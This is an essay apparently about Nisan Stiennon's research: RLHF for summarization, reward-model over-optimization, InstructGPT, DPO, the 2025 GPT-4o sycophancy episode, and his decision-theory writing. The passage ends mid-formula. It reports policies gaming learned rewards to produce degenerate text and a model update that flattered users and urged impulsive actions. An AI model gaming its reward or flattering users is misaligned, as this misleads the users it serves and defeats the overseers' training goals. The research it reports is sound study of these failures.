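# Nisan Stiennon on learning from human feedback and decision theory

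## Training a model to summarize from human comparisons, 2019 to 2020

Nisan Stiennon is a researcher known for work on two subjects. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned predictor of human preferences scores highly. The second is how an agent should reason about its own choices and about other agents. Stiennon has written about this as "Nisan" on the online forum LessWrong since at least 2012, when *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* appeared. According to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Nisan Stiennon*, Stiennon earned a doctorate in algebraic topology at Stanford in 2013, worked at Google from 2014, joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2018 and turned to game theory in 2021.

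Stiennon's best-known work from the OpenAI years is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), a paper on summarizing Reddit posts. It showed at a then unusual scale that people's judgments could train a language model, and OpenAI later built InstructGPT with much the same method. NeurIPS published the paper as *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. According to a footnote, the team randomized the order of four authors, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler and Stiennon, so Stiennon's first place does not indicate the largest contribution. Paul Christiano led the team.

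### The copying problem of 2019

The usual way to fit a language model to a task is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability the model gives to examples people have written. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this objective penalizes an invented fact no more than a poor choice among synonyms, and that it trains the model to imitate bad examples along with good ones. Training on people's judgments of the model's output can avoid both problems.

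Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 from human comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), with Stiennon as joint first author. They used a version with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), showed labelers four outputs at a time and asked for the best one. They fitted a predictor to these choices, then trained GPT-2 to write text that the predictor scored highly. Two of their four tasks were to continue a passage of fiction in a particular style, either cheerfully or with vivid physical detail. For these two tasks 5,000 comparisons were enough, and labelers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for physical detail.

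The models did worse on the two summarization tasks. After training on 60,000 labels, they were what the paper calls "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, though they learned to skip greetings and other preamble.

The model learned to copy partly because copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying. The original model sometimes copied, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced copying. When the authors checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model that had learned from human-written summaries and paraphrased badly.

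As Ziegler and colleagues concede, accuracy alone can hardly explain how strongly labelers preferred copied text. Labelers preferred the copier's output to the human-written Reddit summaries 96% of the time, and preferred the first three sentences of the post to them 97% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked mainly for copying, since this is quick, and so rewarded something other than what the researchers meant by quality. The researchers missed this because they were collecting labels continuously while the model trained, and by the time they identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers had already gone into the predictor.

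### Two remedies

The 2020 project switched to collecting comparisons in large batches. The team sent out a batch, retrained on everything collected so far, and then sent out the next. This gave them time to inspect the labels before bad ones could affect the model. Ziegler and colleagues had already said they planned to make this change.

The other change was that the researchers worked closely with the labelers. OpenAI says there were about 80 labelers, paid by the hour regardless of output. During paid training, new labelers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before each comparison, labelers wrote down their interpretation of each summary without having seen the post. This exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had read the post first. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the labelers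 who performed worst.

On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). Guessing would give 50%. This suggests that a labeler could stand in for a researcher about as well as another researcher could. Across the whole training set, estimated agreement between labelers and researchers was lower, at 73%, and it fell to about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from the task itself, since researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison.

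### The method, step by step

Stiennon and colleagues used the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, about 3 million Reddit posts paired with short summaries their authors wrote. They filtered it to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to keep differences in length from obscuring differences in quality. They avoided training on the more common CNN/Daily Mail news dataset because copying an article's opening sentences already performs very well there.

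Training starts from a GPT-3-style model already trained on a large body of internet text. Supervised fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries turns it into a passable summarizer, which is the first version of the policy. "Policy" here means the model in training, viewed as a rule for choosing each next piece of text.

For each post, the team collected summaries from several sources, including the current policy, earlier policies and the human reference, and asked a labeler to choose the better of two. The public dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

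The comparisons train a reward model, a network that reads a post and a summary and gives the summary a single score. It begins as a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer. For a post x, a summary y₁ that the labeler chose and a summary y₀ that the labeler passed over, training lowers the loss

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) )

averaged over all comparisons. Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose one summary scores 1 point above the other. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the reward model is predicting that a labeler will prefer it 73% of the time. If the labeler did, the loss is 0.31; if the labeler chose the other one, it is 1.31, and training narrows or reverses the gap. Only differences matter to this loss, so the authors shifted the finished scores to give the human references an average of 0.

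The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it once it is complete, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely, while keeping each adjustment small. The main runs went through a million summaries each. The quantity that PPO maximizes is the score less a deduction:

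R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

The fraction is the probability the policy gives the summary divided by the probability the supervised model gave it. Its logarithm, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the supervised model, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. The weight β was 0.05 in the main runs. For example, a summary with a score of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 10, meaning the policy is about 22,000 times more likely to write it than the supervised model was, would lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and end up with 1.5. A summary with a score of 1.6 and a log-ratio of 0 would lose nothing and end up higher.

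The penalty keeps the policy varied and its summaries close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the 2019 experiments, a policy trained for cheerfulness without the penalty wrote strings like "easily easily easily". In the same project, the penalty kept the text natural even when a bug reversed the sign of the reward, because the bug reversed the penalty's sign too. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model, now trained toward low ratings, soon wrote only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The authors were asleep at the time and discovered the problem after training had finished.

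### What labelers made of the summaries

In the main test, labelers chose between a model's summary and the human reference, so a 50% win rate would mean parity. The feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%.

Some of that result is due to length. Labelers tended to like longer summaries, and according to OpenAI the policies drifted to the longest length allowed. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts a labeler's choice from the identity of the two summarizers and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. When the lengths are set equal, the larger model's figure drops to about 65%. Length accounts for roughly a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

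Reddit users wrote the reference summaries for their own posts, and labelers gave only 23% of them a perfect 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The larger feedback model got a perfect score 45% of the time, and the supervised model 20%. OpenAI judged that its models had probably not reached human level, even when they beat the references, because a careful writer could write better summaries than these.

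The models also summarized CNN/Daily Mail articles with no further training. On a scale of 1 to 7, the larger feedback model averaged 5.25, compared with 5.4 for a model of the same size trained on news summaries and 5.54 for the human references, and its summaries were little more than half as long. This is good evidence that the model had learned something about summarizing in general, especially since about two thirds of the Reddit posts concern relationships. It is weaker evidence of high quality, because copying an article's first three sentences scored 6.23. When the researchers looked into why, they found that some news references left out key points or contained facts missing from the article.

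### Pushing the score too far

A reward model predicts labelers' judgments, but it is trained on only a narrow range of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues therefore tested how far they could optimize a policy against one before its predictions became unreliable. They trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the weight of the KL penalty. A lower weight lets the policy move further from its starting point to raise its score. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

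Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers' ratings fell short of the reward model's predictions and then declined, until the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. This is over-optimization, in which pushing a score too far worsens the quality it was meant to measure. Under the heaviest optimization, the summary of a man's question about taking up gymnastics at 28 began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a run of question marks, some swearing and a plea for help. The summary of a post about a broken fridge used nearly the same words, but about a landlord. Both summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

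The pleas may come from a reward model's bias toward summaries that end by asking for advice. In a separate probe, Stiennon and his coauthors added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and are not asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three. Most of the training posts do ask for advice, so a question at the end is usually a sign of a good summary, and a policy optimized hard enough against the reward model will add one even where it doesn't belong. The probe used a later version of the reward model, so this link is a plausible guess. The larger reward model scored the original summary higher about three times in four, but it also scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once about 40% of the time.

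The reward model's predicted score keeps rising after the quality of the summaries starts to fall, so the score alone can't show where quality peaks. Stiennon and his coauthors found the peak by collecting more judgments from the labelers. A KL penalty of the right size keeps the policy from being optimized past that peak, but finding the right size takes new human judgments.

Over-optimization can affect fixed metrics as well as learned rewards. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure of summaries at the time, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human reference. "My boss shouted at my sister" and "My sister shouted at my boss" contain exactly the same words, so the version of ROUGE that counts single words gives them the same score. When someone swapped the people's roles in a summary, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher about 97% of the time.

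To compare ROUGE and the reward models as optimization targets, the authors used best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score. They tested values of N up to 2,048. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the larger feedback model. The reward model agreed with labelers on 62% of those pairs, close to the rate of about 60% at which labelers agreed with each other.

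### How far the claims hold

The length correction adjusts the evaluation, but the reward model is also biased toward longer summaries. People made small edits that improved summaries. When an edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time, and human judges preferred it just as often. When an edit made the summary shorter, the figures were 66% for the reward model and 76% for people (the main text gives 63% for the reward model, which leaves a similar gap). A policy trained on these scores will pad its summaries, which does little damage under a 48-token cap but would do more in a task without one.

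The method is also limited by the compute and labor it requires. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and the labels took thousands of hours of labelers' time and much of the researchers' own. OpenAI responds that a small model trained with human feedback beat a much larger one trained without it, so feedback may take fewer resources than a larger model to get good results on a particular task.

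The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly, while the feedback models also drew on the judgments of trained, paid and monitored labelers. The 18-point difference between 61% and 43% therefore reflects both the method and the care that went into the data. The most serious gap in the experiment is that it doesn't separate the two, which would require paying the same labelers to spend the same hours writing excellent summaries and then fine-tuning a model on those. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" says this was too expensive and leaves it for later work. It still argues for feedback on the grounds that judging is often easier than doing, so comparisons should remain available on tasks where good demonstrations take rare skill or a great deal of time. That argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it, because summarizing Reddit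 posts is not such a task.

The results show that a learned model of human judgment can be a better training target than imitation of the available text or a word-overlap score, provided that researchers monitor the labelers and stop training before the summaries get worse. The researchers decided what made a summary good and taught that standard to the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues accept that this approach would be inadequate where people disagree about what the model should do, and they suggest including members of the groups the model affects, both to define good behavior and to work as labelers.

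The paper attributes its methods partly to longer-term concern about misalignment, the gap between what AI systems do and what people want from them. A false summary is a mild case, since anyone can catch it by reading the original. The authors expect more capable systems doing more important work to make mistakes that are harder to spot and more harmful if missed. Their 2020 method would not be enough for those cases, because it needs people who can tell which of two outputs is better. They propose to work next on tasks where people cannot easily tell, and suggest training other models to help the evaluators judge.

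## What the summarization paper led to, 2021 to 2026

The core of the 2020 method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers, with essentially the same loss that Stiennon's team later used, and trained the agents to maximize that reward. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

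Ziegler and colleagues brought this approach to language models in 2019. The 2020 paper added larger models, batches of carefully checked labels, a measured curve of over-optimization and a public dataset of comparisons. But collecting labels in large batches gives the policy longer to find weaknesses in the learned reward before new comparisons correct them. Christiano and colleagues had found that collecting comparisons continuously stopped the agent from exploiting such weaknesses.

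### Summarizing whole books

The 2020 paper left open how to train models on tasks that people cannot easily judge. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI took up that question in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Stiennon, the fourth of seven authors, worked on the project full-time for most of its duration. A labeler would normally have to read a novel to compare two summaries of it, which the team estimated would make each data point over 50 times as expensive.

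They avoided this by splitting the task. A program cuts the book into passages and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins these summaries in groups, typically of 10 to 13, and the model summarizes each group. This continues until one summary covers the whole book. A labeler only ever compares two summaries of a short text. The rest of the training closely followed the 2020 procedure, except that labelers had to judge each summary relative to its length, partly so that the model would not learn to write the longest summary allowed.

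For the main test, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads and had two labelers read each book, write a summary and rate the other summaries. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 on just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

Splitting the book into passages causes some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model had only that passage and some earlier summaries, and its summary described a marriage proposal. Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, so a labeler judging a higher-level summary could not catch a mistake made at a lower level. The method lets people supervise a task without doing all of it, but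 it does not guarantee that their separate judgments produce a good judgment of the whole.

The book project also included a version of the experiment that had been too expensive in 2020. The same trained labelers wrote summaries of passages and compared the model's summaries, so the labor was of equal quality. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat a model trained on 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons also took a third as long to collect as written summaries. This is good evidence that the 2020 result was not just due to careless Reddit summaries, although the advantage appeared only after the model had been trained on many good examples.

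### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

InstructGPT applied the method to a wide range of instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that their procedure follows the 2019 and 2020 papers. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2020 paper with Stiennon, are also authors of the 2022 paper, but Stiennon is not. The team kept the supervised fine-tuning, reward model, PPO with a KL penalty, and close work with labelers.

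The data changed most. The prompts came mainly from customers using OpenAI's models, and only about 4% of them asked for a summary. About 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. Ranking nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons and is much faster than asking about each pair separately. The researchers also mixed some of the original next-word training into the reinforcement learning, because PPO alone made the model worse at several standard language tests.

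Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models' answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

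The comparison with GPT-3 overstates the effect of preference training, because InstructGPT had also learned from the contractors' written answers. A fairer baseline is a supervised model trained on those answers, and InstructGPT beat it about 73% of the time. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The labelers' instructions may also have caused some of the model's faults. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

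OpenAI trained ChatGPT on conversations, using much the same method as for InstructGPT, and released it in November 2022. InstructGPT is therefore the documented link between the summarization paper and ChatGPT.

### Formulas for over-optimization

Each point on the 2020 over-optimization curve required new human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the human judges with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's outputs with the gold model.

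Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. The gold score R, set to 0 at the start, follows

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means that the gain runs out sooner. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which is at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Under the first formula, all the improvement is gone at twice the peak distance. Under the second, it is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

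For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, a result that Gao and colleagues take from an appendix to the 2020 paper. They chose their best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

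The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as ending training early would, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If the finding holds generally, the penalty used in the 2020 paper limits how far the policy moves but does not reduce how much it exploits the reward model at a given distance.

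They suggest that β mostly reflects outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. More data should reduce such errors, but it is harder to say by how much. Stiennon and colleagues had found that doubling the number of comparisons raised reward model accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Gao and colleagues found no equally clear pattern for α and β as the data grew, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) identifies the lack of an explicit law for dataset size as a gap in their work.

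The biggest limitation is that the gold model stands in for the labelers. The experiment can measure how much a proxy differs from its labels, but not how much those labels differ from what people want.

### A test bed for other methods

The 2020 comparisons found a second use as a benchmark. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used them to test a simpler way to train on preferences, known as DPO. For the policy that best balances score against KL penalty, the score of an output equals β log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)] plus a term that is the same for every output to a given prompt, so the term cancels when one output is compared with another. DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss in place of the score, which lets the comparisons train the policy directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning:

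loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π_SFT(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₀|x)/π_SFT(y₀|x)] )

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, as in the 2020 reward, and y₁ is again the output that the labeler chose.

GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of the TL;DR posts better than the human references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a separate test, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose long and repetitive summaries more often than people did, so the researchers added conciseness to the judging criteria in the prompt. Automated judges can evidently have the same bias toward length as the 2020 reward models.

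Over-optimization occurs even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula above also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

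Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the whole 2020 pipeline with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models again did better, and the two larger ones beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. The 2020 figure of roughly 70% came from human judges, so the two are not comparable.

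The reproduction also showed how much the method depends on details the original paper barely discusses. The reward model's score is meaningful only at the token that marks the end of the text, so Huang and colleagues gave any summary without that token a fixed score of −1. If the same token is also used for padding, training can exclude it, and the model may never learn to end its summaries.

Two runs of the smallest model over-optimized badly. They earned a higher reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run its words together without spaces. An independent team using different models had thus reproduced the summarization paper's over-optimization as well as its success. The team also found that DPO's implied scores predicted labelers' choices less accurately than an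 ordinary reward model did at all three model sizes, which is a reason not to treat the two methods as interchangeable.

### Preference training since 2025

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. A program can check the answer to a math problem or run code against tests, and a language model can compare outputs using written principles. Neither kind of signal is new, but both reduce the need for human labelers. Automatic checks are least useful for qualities such as tact, where the reward still has to come from human judgment or a model of it.

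A failure of this kind reached ChatGPT's users in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o on April 25 that made it noticeably more eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

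According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI said that training had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings and too little to what satisfied them over time. A thumbs-up rates one reply rather than comparing two, but training hard on it risks the same over-optimization.

The gold-model experiments do not cover this kind of failure, because the users did approve of the replies, so predicting their ratings more accurately would not have helped. OpenAI said it would refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affects the whole industry and has no easy fix.

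Stiennon and colleagues warned in 2020 that malicious actors could use human feedback to train a model to manipulate people or make them dependent on it. The GPT-4o update shows that a company can get some of the same behavior while trying to make its product more helpful.

### Did RLHF research help safety?

ChatGPT's success sharpened a dispute about whether safety researchers should have developed RLHF at all. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the decision to work on it between 2017 and 2020. He argued that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people evaluate an AI system's actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly, and that researchers needed to get the basic version working before they could study its harder problems. He expects the basic version to fail eventually, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system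 might behave well until it can do serious harm. He also does not count all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

The main objection is that RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up a dangerous race. Christiano answered that RLHF mattered little commercially, since imitation learning "works nearly as well". A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which the critic saw as little more than GPT-3 with RLHF. The critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities.

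The evidence favors the critic on the narrower point about imitation. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to its supervised baseline 73% of the time, a large margin, and in the book experiment the advantage of comparisons grew with more data. But labelers' preferences don't measure revenue, and the $10 billion figure is a guess. ChatGPT also learned from written examples and gave the public a free and easy way to talk to a model, so its success doesn't show what RLHF alone was worth.

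A commenter in the same discussion replied that RLHF would probably have been developed even without safety researchers. The commenter credited ChatGPT to John Schulman's team at OpenAI, saying that the team already focused on reinforcement learning and would probably have developed RLHF or something equally good. If so, the safety researchers brought the commercial benefits forward by less than the critic supposes. But this would also weaken the case for their work, because they could have left RLHF to product teams and concentrated on the problems it does not solve.

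The defense therefore depends on what RLHF made possible afterwards. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* cites Christiano calling it a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge. The book-summarization project is an early example, since it used RLHF to study how people can supervise tasks too large for them to check. But even according to the reply defending RLHF, most of the follow-up work had not worked well with GPT-3. That makes it harder to argue that the early start led to much safety research that would not otherwise have happened in time.

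## How an agent should reason about choices it will not make, 2012 to 2018

Stiennon's writing on decision theory began eight years before the summarization paper and concerns a different problem. A textbook decision-maker lists its possible actions, works out what would happen if it took each one, and takes the one with the best expected result. The second step is hard because the decision-maker will take only one of the actions, so it must reason about what would follow from actions it never takes.

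In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes ("two-boxing") always gets $1,000 more than taking only the second ("one-boxing"). Yet agents who one-box leave with $1,000,000, and agents who two-box leave with $1,000.

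In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. In the version Stiennon used in 2012, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If the other player cooperates with probability p, the average payoff is 2p − 1 for cooperating and 2p for defecting. Defecting is therefore better by 1 for any p, even though both players would do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

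That calculation follows causal decision theory, in which an agent compares actions while holding fixed everything its action does not cause. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that this goes wrong when the players are identical deterministic programs. Neither player's action causes the other's, but the two must match, so each player gets 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, which makes cooperating better. Many decision theorists hold instead that defecting against one's own copy is rational.

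In evidential decision theory, an agent treats each action as evidence and evaluates it by what it should expect given that it takes that action. The theory recommends one-boxing and cooperating with a copy. But an agent that is certain what it will do gives every other action probability zero, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Giving the other actions a small probability does not solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays had corrupted it. Given that it takes the best action, it should expect to be malfunctioning and would pay a lot to be reset. Its estimate therefore reflects what could cause the action instead of the effects it wanted to predict.

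Logic has a similar problem. If an agent is a fixed program that outputs 1, then "the program outputs 2" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything. Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives the example that a different choice would have made Santa appear, which is then both true and provable. Such proofs can lead an agent to choose badly. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 might find a proof that taking the $10 leads to $0. It would then take the $5, and "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" would be true because it never takes the $10. Ordinary logic lacks an account of logical counterfactuals, meaning what would follow if an agent's fixed program gave an output that it does not give.

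### An agent built from proofs

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov found a way to keep such proofs out. Nisan's 2012 post *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* credits them with the ideas and writes out the proofs in full. Slepnev's agent is a program with access to an imaginary device that can tell whether any given statement has a proof. Stiennon's agent is a formula in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It refers to itself and to a "world" formula that turns choices into payoffs, and it follows these rules in order:

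1. If arithmetic proves that the agent will take one action, take the other.
2. If arithmetic proves that cooperating pays some amount a and defecting pays some amount b, and a is larger, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

Slepnev calls the first rule "playing chicken with the universe". The rule never takes effect if arithmetic proves only true statements. If arithmetic proved that the agent would cooperate, the agent would defect, making the proven statement false. The agent therefore cannot prove what it will do, so it cannot dismiss an action on the grounds that it won't take that action.

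Now let the formula play the Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. The players are the same formula with different position numbers, 0 and 1, so it takes some work to prove that they act alike. Stiennon's argument runs as follows:

- Suppose player 0 cooperates because of rule 2. Cooperating can only pay 1 or −1, and defecting can only pay 0 or 2, so the proof must have found 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. (A proof of any other figure would amount to a proof that the player won't take that action, which rule 1 excludes.)
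- With those payoffs, player 1 must cooperate if player 0 does and defect if player 0 does. Arithmetic therefore proves that the players act alike.
- It follows that cooperating also pays player 1 more, 1 against 0, so player 1 cooperates too. The same reasoning works with the players exchanged.
- The players also match in the strange cases where rule 1 applies. Both defect if arithmetic is inconsistent, and both cooperate if it is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.
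- The players thus match in every case, and arithmetic can prove this without assuming its own consistency. Each player has a proof that cooperating pays 1 and defecting pays 0, so each cooperates.

The last step assumes that rule 1 does not apply. This requires Peano arithmetic to remain consistent when its own consistency is added as an axiom. Few mathematicians doubt this, but the agent cannot prove it.

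Commenters helped repair the post. The original proof used Löb's theorem, by which a system that proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true" also proves the statement. Slepnev commented that the theorem should not be needed, and Stiennon later posted the argument above. Stiennon had also left one case as a conjecture. The agent cooperates only if it finds a proof and otherwise defects, so it might have failed with the labels switched, when two "defectors" get 1 each and two "cooperators" get 0. A proof in the comments shows that both players still choose the better action. After another exchange, Stiennon corrected a claim that the function underlying the agent was recursive (computable). No program can decide in general which statements arithmetic proves, so the formula defines a choice that a computer could not work out by following its rules.

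The 2012 result shows that a deterministic agent can compare its options sensibly and cooperate with a copy of itself. Stiennon left open how to handle unequal payoffs, more than two actions and uncertainty, and how to make such an agent computable. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* is one of the later works that cite the post.

### When the predictor is one step behind

By 2018 Stiennon was using logical inductors, algorithms that assign steadily improving probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. A logical inductor works like a betting market in which simulated traders bet on statements, and the prices at stage n serve as the probabilities Pₙ. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen thanks Stiennon for working through an earlier version of a related proposal.

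An agent that uses a logical inductor can also take $5 over $10, as Scott Garrabrant explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). A trader with most of the market's money can keep betting that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The bet is void whenever the agent takes the $5, so the trader never loses money and the agent never learns that the bet was wrong. One remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random so that no action has probability zero.

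In February 2018 Stiennon took up a problem in which random exploration backfires. Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is slightly weaker than the agent. The agent uses the beliefs of stage n and the predictor those of stage n − 1. The payoff is

U = 1,000,000 × Pₙ₋₁(the agent one-boxes) + 1,000 if the agent two-boxes

Suppose the agent almost always one-boxes. The predictor learns this, so one-boxing pays about 1,000,000. When the agent occasionally two-boxes at random, the predictor still gives one-boxing a probability near 1, so the agent collects about 1,001,000. Two-boxing now looks better, so the agent switches to it. The predictor learns this too, and the payoff falls to roughly 1,000 if exploration is rare enough.

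Stiennon's answer was to make exploration predictable. The agent explores exactly when a much earlier stage k gives exploration a probability below some small number ε. Because this rule is self-referential, stage k cannot predict whether the agent will explore, but later stages can by checking the probability stage k gave. If the agent is going to explore by two-boxing, the predictor therefore gives one-boxing a probability near 0, so two-boxing yields only about 1,000. The agent compares this with 1,000,000 and one-boxes.

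The drawback is that the agent judges the untaken action by its old beliefs, which leave out everything it has learned since stage k. Stiennon's example adds a bonus of 1,000,000 for two-boxing if a statement X is true, where X looks like a fair coin flip to the predictor. The agent knows whether X is true and should two-box only if it is. If the agent does this, the predictor gives one-boxing a probability of 1/2, so one-boxing is worth 500,000 when X is false. But the agent uses its old beliefs to value two-boxing at 1,000 plus half the bonus, or 501,000, so it two-boxes by mistake.

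To correct this, Stiennon wanted to combine stage k's ignorance about exploration with stage n's knowledge of everything else. That takes a variable Y that carries the news about X but no information about the agent's action A. The agent then computes

Pₙ(outcome | A = a) = Σ_y Pₖ(outcome | A = a, Y = y) × Pₙ(Y = y)

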